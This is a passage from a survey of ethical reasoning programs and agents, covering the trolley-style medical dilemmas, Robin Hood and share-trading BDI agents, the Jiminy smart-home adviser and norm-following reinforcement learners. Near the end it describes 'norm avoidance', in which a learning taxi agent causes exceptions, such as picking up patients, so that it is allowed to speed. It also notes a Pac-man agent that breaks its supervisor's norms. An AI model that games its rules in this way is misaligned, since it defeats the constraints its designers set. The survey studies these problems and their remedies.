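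| Principle | Permitted, if the Good is helpfulness | Permitted, if the Good is the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | all three | all three |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits at least equal costs | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all three | all three |
| Ban on killing | none | none |
| Kant's rule against using people merely as means | none | none |
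| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Act utilitarianism reverses its verdict because the net weights change from −5, 5 and 20 to 60, 50 and 40. When an unchanged patient counts as much as a cured one, the treatment that cures the fewest people comes out best. A placebo that neither cured nor killed anyone would score 100, more than any of the three treatments. The separate models make this effect easy to find, because one can replace the theory of the Good and see which verdicts change.

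The doctrine of double effect forbids Gamma under both theories because the deaths are a means to cures. The program derives this from causal links, as the trolley program does. Other verdicts depend more heavily on what the programmer wrote. Rule utilitarianism permits all three treatments because Berreby and colleagues classified them under one rule, "giving uncertain cures", whose total weight under helpfulness is 20. If Alpha had its own rule, that rule would weigh −5 and Alpha would be impermissible.

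The rule based on Kant is too strict. It forbids any action with a consequence that involves people and isn't the action's aim, and the program counts leaving patients unchanged as such a consequence. The rule would therefore forbid a treatment that cured 99 patients, harmed nobody and left one as ill as before.

Berreby and colleagues restrict the framework to assessing treatments and leave open what an agent does with the result. Counting the principles each treatment satisfies wouldn't settle the choice, since Beta and Gamma each satisfy four of the eight under helpfulness. The doctor can't withhold treatment, although the ban on killing would require it. Berreby and colleagues planned to add desires, an explicit account of intention, and plans with more than one action.

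### From awareness to rightness

The judgement process that Cointe and colleagues proposed in 2016 does end in a choice. It has four stages:

1. In the awareness stage, the agent assesses the situation and forms beliefs and desires.
2. In the evaluation stage, it works out which actions it wants to perform and which it can perform.
3. In the goodness stage, it uses moral values and rules to identify the moral actions.
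4. In the rightness stage, it applies several ethical principles, ranked by preference, and selects an action.

Their demonstration, also in answer set programming, is about Robin Hood, who can give to people, steal from them, tax them, court them or wait. He wants to court Marian and steal from anyone rich. His moral rule is that generosity to the poor is good, and Paul is the only poor person. Giving to Paul is therefore moral, but Robin doesn't particularly want to do it. The table lists his principles by their names in the program, with the most preferred at the top.

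| Principle | Actions that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| perfAct | none |
| dutNR | give to Paul |
| desNR | rob Prince John, rob Peter, court Marian |
| dutFst | give to Paul |
| nR | every action |
| desFst | rob Prince John, rob Peter, court Marian |

`perfAct` requires an action to be possible, moral and desired, and no action is all three. The program moves down to `dutNR`, which only the gift to Paul satisfies, so Robin gives to Paul. If the programmer swapped `dutNR` and `desNR`, the program would count both robberies and courting Marian as rightful, and wouldn't choose among them. Robin's rules don't condemn robbing the rich, because they cover generosity only towards the poor.

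Cointe and colleagues did not implement the function that assesses the situation. They entered beliefs such as "Paul is poor" directly. In another part of the demonstration, Little John gives to Peter, and Robin judges him unethical because this gift isn't among the actions Robin considers rightful. When the programmers replace Robin's beliefs with Little John's, who thinks that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, Robin judges the same gift ethical. His judgment changes because the two men disagree about who is poor, which the awareness stage is supposed to establish.

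An agent can judge others with no information about them, as Robin first does, or with some or all of their beliefs, values and principles. When the agent has no information, the program uses negation as failure and labels an action unethical whenever it can't show that the judge would have chosen it. Little John would therefore be unethical if he merely waited. The rule doesn't distinguish between a wrong action and one that is acceptable but not the best, as most people do.

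### A share trader with moral rules

*Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) explains how further principles can break a tie. It returns to the murderer who asks where a friend is hiding, and adds an option that Ganascia's programs lacked, refusing to answer. The speaker knows that if he refuses, the murderer will kill him instead of his friend. His moral rules forbid lying and endangering others. His preferred principle accepts any possible action that at least one moral rule or desire supports, so it accepts lying, telling the truth and refusing. The next principle requires that an action break no moral rule. Only refusing satisfies it, because no rule forbids the speaker from endangering himself, so he refuses and is killed.

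The main advance was to run the judgement process in a simulated stock market. The agents run on JaCaMo, a platform for programming groups of BDI agents. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) explain in their workshop slides, *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management*, that they chose investment because people already invest according to many different ethics, including Islamic and ecological ones.

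Every minute, each agent updates its beliefs with the prices, trading volumes and averages for each share, and with what has happened to its orders. These beliefs determine which orders it can afford. A simple trading rule makes buying desirable when the short-term average price is above the long-term average and selling desirable when it is below, but reverses this if the price has moved unusually far from its recent mean. The agent then applies its moral rules and ethical principles and sends the selected orders to the market. It thus perceives, evaluates and acts in a continuous loop, unlike the trolley and Robin Hood programs.

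The programmers still supply the agents' values and moral rules, which they based on material that ethical-investment and consumer organisations had published online. They also told the agents each company's industry and environmental labels. Under these rules, trading in the electricity company EDF, for example, is immoral because nuclear power conflicts with promoting renewable energy, but moral because it helps to fight climate change.

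The market contained ten agents that used this ethics, ten that only speculated and 50 that placed random orders. Each agent started with a random portfolio worth about €500. The table shows the ethical agents' trades over ten 30-minute simulations.

| Share | Moral status | Purchases | Sales | Share of all trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB Science | neutral | 6,242 | 5,928 | 23% |
| Accor | neutral | 7,665 | 7,349 | 29% |
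| EDF | both moral and immoral | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Legrand | moral | 12,948 | 12,284 | 48% |

The absence of EDF trades is good evidence that the moral rules controlled what the agents did. The result for Legrand is harder to interpret. Cointe and colleagues attribute its popularity to the company's environmental label, but they give no corresponding figures for the ten speculators, so price movements could explain part of it.

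They also write that the agents traded the neutral shares only when no more ethical investment was possible, but the printed rules don't guarantee this. An order for Accor satisfies the principle "possible, wanted and not immoral". An order for Legrand satisfies a more preferred principle, which also requires the order to be moral. Under the printed rules, a more preferred principle can rule out the Accor order only if some action satisfies that principle but not "possible, wanted and not immoral". Legrand orders satisfy both principles, so they never rule out an order for Accor.

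The agents' EDF holdings also stayed the same throughout. An ecological investor who received nuclear shares at random would probably sell them, but these agents judged both buying and selling to be wrong, so they kept the shares. Their rules evaluate only trades, not holdings. Cointe and colleagues also note that the agents can't represent degrees of rightness and that the experiments don't include uncertain consequences. They suggest adding reasoning about causes and cite the framework with four models as a step in that direction.

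### Adopting norms and verifying choices

The trading agents keep the same morals for the whole simulation. In *Grafting Norms onto the BDI Agent Model*, a chapter in Trappl's 2015 volume, Tufiş and Ganascia extended a BDI agent so that it can detect a norm, reason about it, and then adopt or dismiss it. The agent can therefore revise its norms, but somebody still has to express them in a form it can process.

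In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis and colleagues gave a BDI agent an ethical policy for ranking its plans. They used model checking to verify that the agent selects the most ethical plan available, as far as it can tell from its beliefs. Model checking searches the states that a model of the system can reach for any that violate a stated property. This gives a stronger result than testing a few cases, but it does not check whether the policy is sound or the agent's beliefs are true, so a verified agent could still push a man it mistook for a rock.

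*Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) describes further limits of checking an agent before its release. The agent may have too many states to check. Programmers often have to rewrite the agent in the model checker's language, partly by hand, and nothing guarantees that the rewritten version behaves like the original. An agent that learns may also acquire new goals or rules after the check.

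Costantini therefore has agents check themselves while they run. The designer writes an expression that can contain four parts:

- events that start the check
- a property that should hold during some period
- later events that should or shouldn't happen
- a remedy if the property fails

For the care-home robot, the starting event might be giving a patient a painkiller. The property would be that the robot gives no second dose within four hours, and the remedy would be to call a nurse. A remedy can also change the agent itself, for example by replacing a faulty component. Costantini implemented such expressions and ran experiments with them. The agent monitors only what the designer thought relevant, so it won't detect a harm that nobody anticipated.

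### A smart home with three advisers

People with different interests may want different norms for the same machine. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, designed an adviser that combines the norms of several stakeholders. Their example is a smart home whose sensors detect a teenager smoking marijuana in his room. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the law each contribute norms, from which the system builds these arguments:

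| Argument | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Don't alert the police, because alerting the parents is enough |
| B | Law | Alert the police, because a minor is doing something illegal |
| C | Manufacturer | Don't report customers to the police unless the law requires it |
| D | Child | If the marijuana is medicine, one can't infer that smoking it is illegal |
| E | Observation | The marijuana isn't medicine |

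B conflicts with A and C, D undermines B, and E defeats D. The system looks for sets of arguments that don't conflict with one another and that contain an answer to every objection, then keeps the sets it can't enlarge. These sets play a role similar to that of answer sets. Here there are two, {B, E} and {A, C, E}, so the home needs a way to choose between them.

Liao and colleagues assign values to the arguments and rank those values, with legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. Under the "democratic" principle, one set of arguments is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second, the first has a value of equal or higher rank. The set {B, E} includes legality, the highest-ranked value, so the home alerts the police.

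Despite its name, this principle lets the highest-ranked value outweigh any number of lower ones. Liao and colleagues didn't want the law to automatically override the other stakeholders, but with legality at the top, an argument from the law can lose only if another argument defeats it first. That would happen without observation E, because the child's claim about medicine would stand and defeat B. The home then wouldn't call the police. Adding E reverses that conclusion, so the reasoning is non-monotonic.

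A second principle, called "elitist", compares the sets by their least important values. Both sets contain health, the lowest-ranked value, so they tie and the home reaches no verdict. Someone therefore has to choose the principle as well as the ranking of values.

The system can explain its decision by listing the norms and observations that support B and stating why it rejected each objection. Part of this explanation is circular, since the system rejects A because it accepts B, and accepts B partly because it rejects A. The ranking of values determines the choice between them, so the explanation has to include it. Liao and colleagues recognise this and would also show people the alternative set that the system didn't choose.

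Liao and colleagues report no experiment. They assume the home can turn sensor data into statements such as "a child is smoking marijuana", and that somebody provides the ranking. They suggest certification authorities might provide it, or the user might when little is at stake.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a later version of Jiminy that relies less on a fixed order. It first checks how the stakeholders' arguments relate to each other. If that doesn't settle the matter, it combines their norms, which may produce arguments that no stakeholder could make alone. It uses rules about which stakeholder should prevail in the given context only if both steps fail. Alcaraz still sees several drawbacks: stakeholders have to reveal their private reasons to one another, somebody has to write many rules, and the adviser requires advance knowledge of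 what each action will lead to.

### Norms for agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It can learn to act in complicated settings without a programmer describing every situation, but it may also learn to break rules when doing so increases its reward. A logic program can either filter the agent's actions or change what it learns.

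*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), by Emery Neufeld and colleagues, describes a supervisor for an agent that plays Pac-man. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves before each turn, and the agent chooses the best remaining move based on what it has learned. Pac-man still occasionally ate a forbidden ghost in the comparison by Hatschka and colleagues.

Neufeld later designed an agent that learns to follow norms during training. For each action it keeps two estimates, one of the reward and one of the number of violations that will follow. It discards actions whose expected violations exceed a limit and picks the one with the highest reward from the rest. Suppose a taxi has these options:

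| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 |
| Drive at the speed limit | 0.05 | 6 |
| Speed | 0.9 | 10 |

The taxi drives at the speed limit if the programmer sets the threshold at 0.1, and waits if the threshold is 0. If every option exceeds the threshold, the taxi chooses one with the fewest expected violations, so it can still act where a program with strict integrity constraints would have no answer set. But because it counts violations, it treats speeding and hitting a pedestrian as equally bad if each breaks one norm.

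Alcaraz combined this agent with ideas from Jiminy in a system called π-NoCCHIO. The stakeholders' models now act as a judge that examines each action after the agent has taken it:

1. The judge determines which norms apply in the new situation.
2. It checks whether the agent complies with them.
3. If the agent doesn't comply with a norm, the judge builds the stakeholders' arguments about that norm and works out whether they establish an exception.
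4. If they don't, it reports a violation, and the agent updates its estimates.

Suppose a taxi is speeding. One stakeholder's model may contain the argument that the taxi is carrying a patient to hospital, which defeats the ban on speeding. Another may contain the argument that the patient has only a minor injury, which defeats the first argument and restores the ban. The agent doesn't need to represent any of this reasoning, because it learns from the resulting violation signals. The judge also doesn't have to predict an action's consequences, which avoids one of Jiminy's drawbacks.

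AJAR, an earlier system that Alcaraz had helped to design, instead turned arguments into numbers. Each of its judges was responsible for one moral value and scored an action by the arguments for and against it, for example two-thirds if two accepted arguments favoured it and one opposed it. AJAR then merged these scores with the reward for the task. Simply adding them lets a large enough reward outweigh a moral objection. π-NoCCHIO avoids this by considering violations before reward.

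The choice between filtering and training affects how easily people can revise the norms. With a filter, a new exception takes effect at the next move, because the reasoner runs before each move. If the norms change after training, the agent's estimates still reflect the old ones, so it has to learn again. But a trained agent can take account of violations several steps ahead, whereas a filter that examines only the next move may let the agent reach a position where every option breaks a norm.

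Exceptions also create a problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, because a learning agent may discover that it can make an exception apply. If the taxi may speed with a patient on board and speeding brings more reward, it could learn to pick up patients in order to speed. Ann's program had a similar fault when `emergency` was among the abducibles, but it could only assume an emergency, whereas a learning agent can cause one. Alcaraz compares several remedies in simulations that vary whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, and whether the agent could reach its goal without breaking any norm.

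Alcaraz evaluates π-NoCCHIO in four versions of a simulated taxi environment, measuring reward and violations during training. Somebody still has to supply the norms in a structured form. To reduce the work of listing exceptions, Alcaraz develops an algorithm that extracts arguments from data and compares its accuracy with a standard classifier's on several datasets.

### The systems compared

The table compares six of these systems. The published tests all use invented cases or simulations. The stock market test comes closest to a real setting, but even there the programmers supplied the companies' moral status.

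| System | Perception | Goals | Several principles | Action | Revision | Explanation | Tests outside toy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berreby and colleagues, four models | Facts entered by hand | Aims entered by hand | Eight, not combined | None | Change the program and rerun it | Causal trace | No, one medical dilemma |
| Cointe and colleagues, Robin Hood | Beliefs entered by hand | Desires entered by hand | Ranked | Selects an action | Change the beliefs and rerun it | Names the deciding principle | No, one story |
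| Cointe and colleagues, share trader | Market data every minute | Profit | Ranked | Buys and sells | Market beliefs update, morals stay fixed | Names the deciding principle | No, simulated market |
| Liao and colleagues, Jiminy | Assumed | No separate goals | Stakeholders' norms, with ranked values | Recommends an action | New observations can defeat arguments | Accepted and rejected arguments | No, one worked example |
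| Neufeld and colleagues, supervisor | State of the game | Winning the game | One set of norms | Plays the game | New norms apply at the next move | Norm that forbids a move | No, Pac-man |
| Alcaraz, π-NoCCHIO | State of the simulation | Task reward | Stakeholders' norms | Drives a simulated taxi | New norms require more training | Arguments about each norm | No, simulated taxi |
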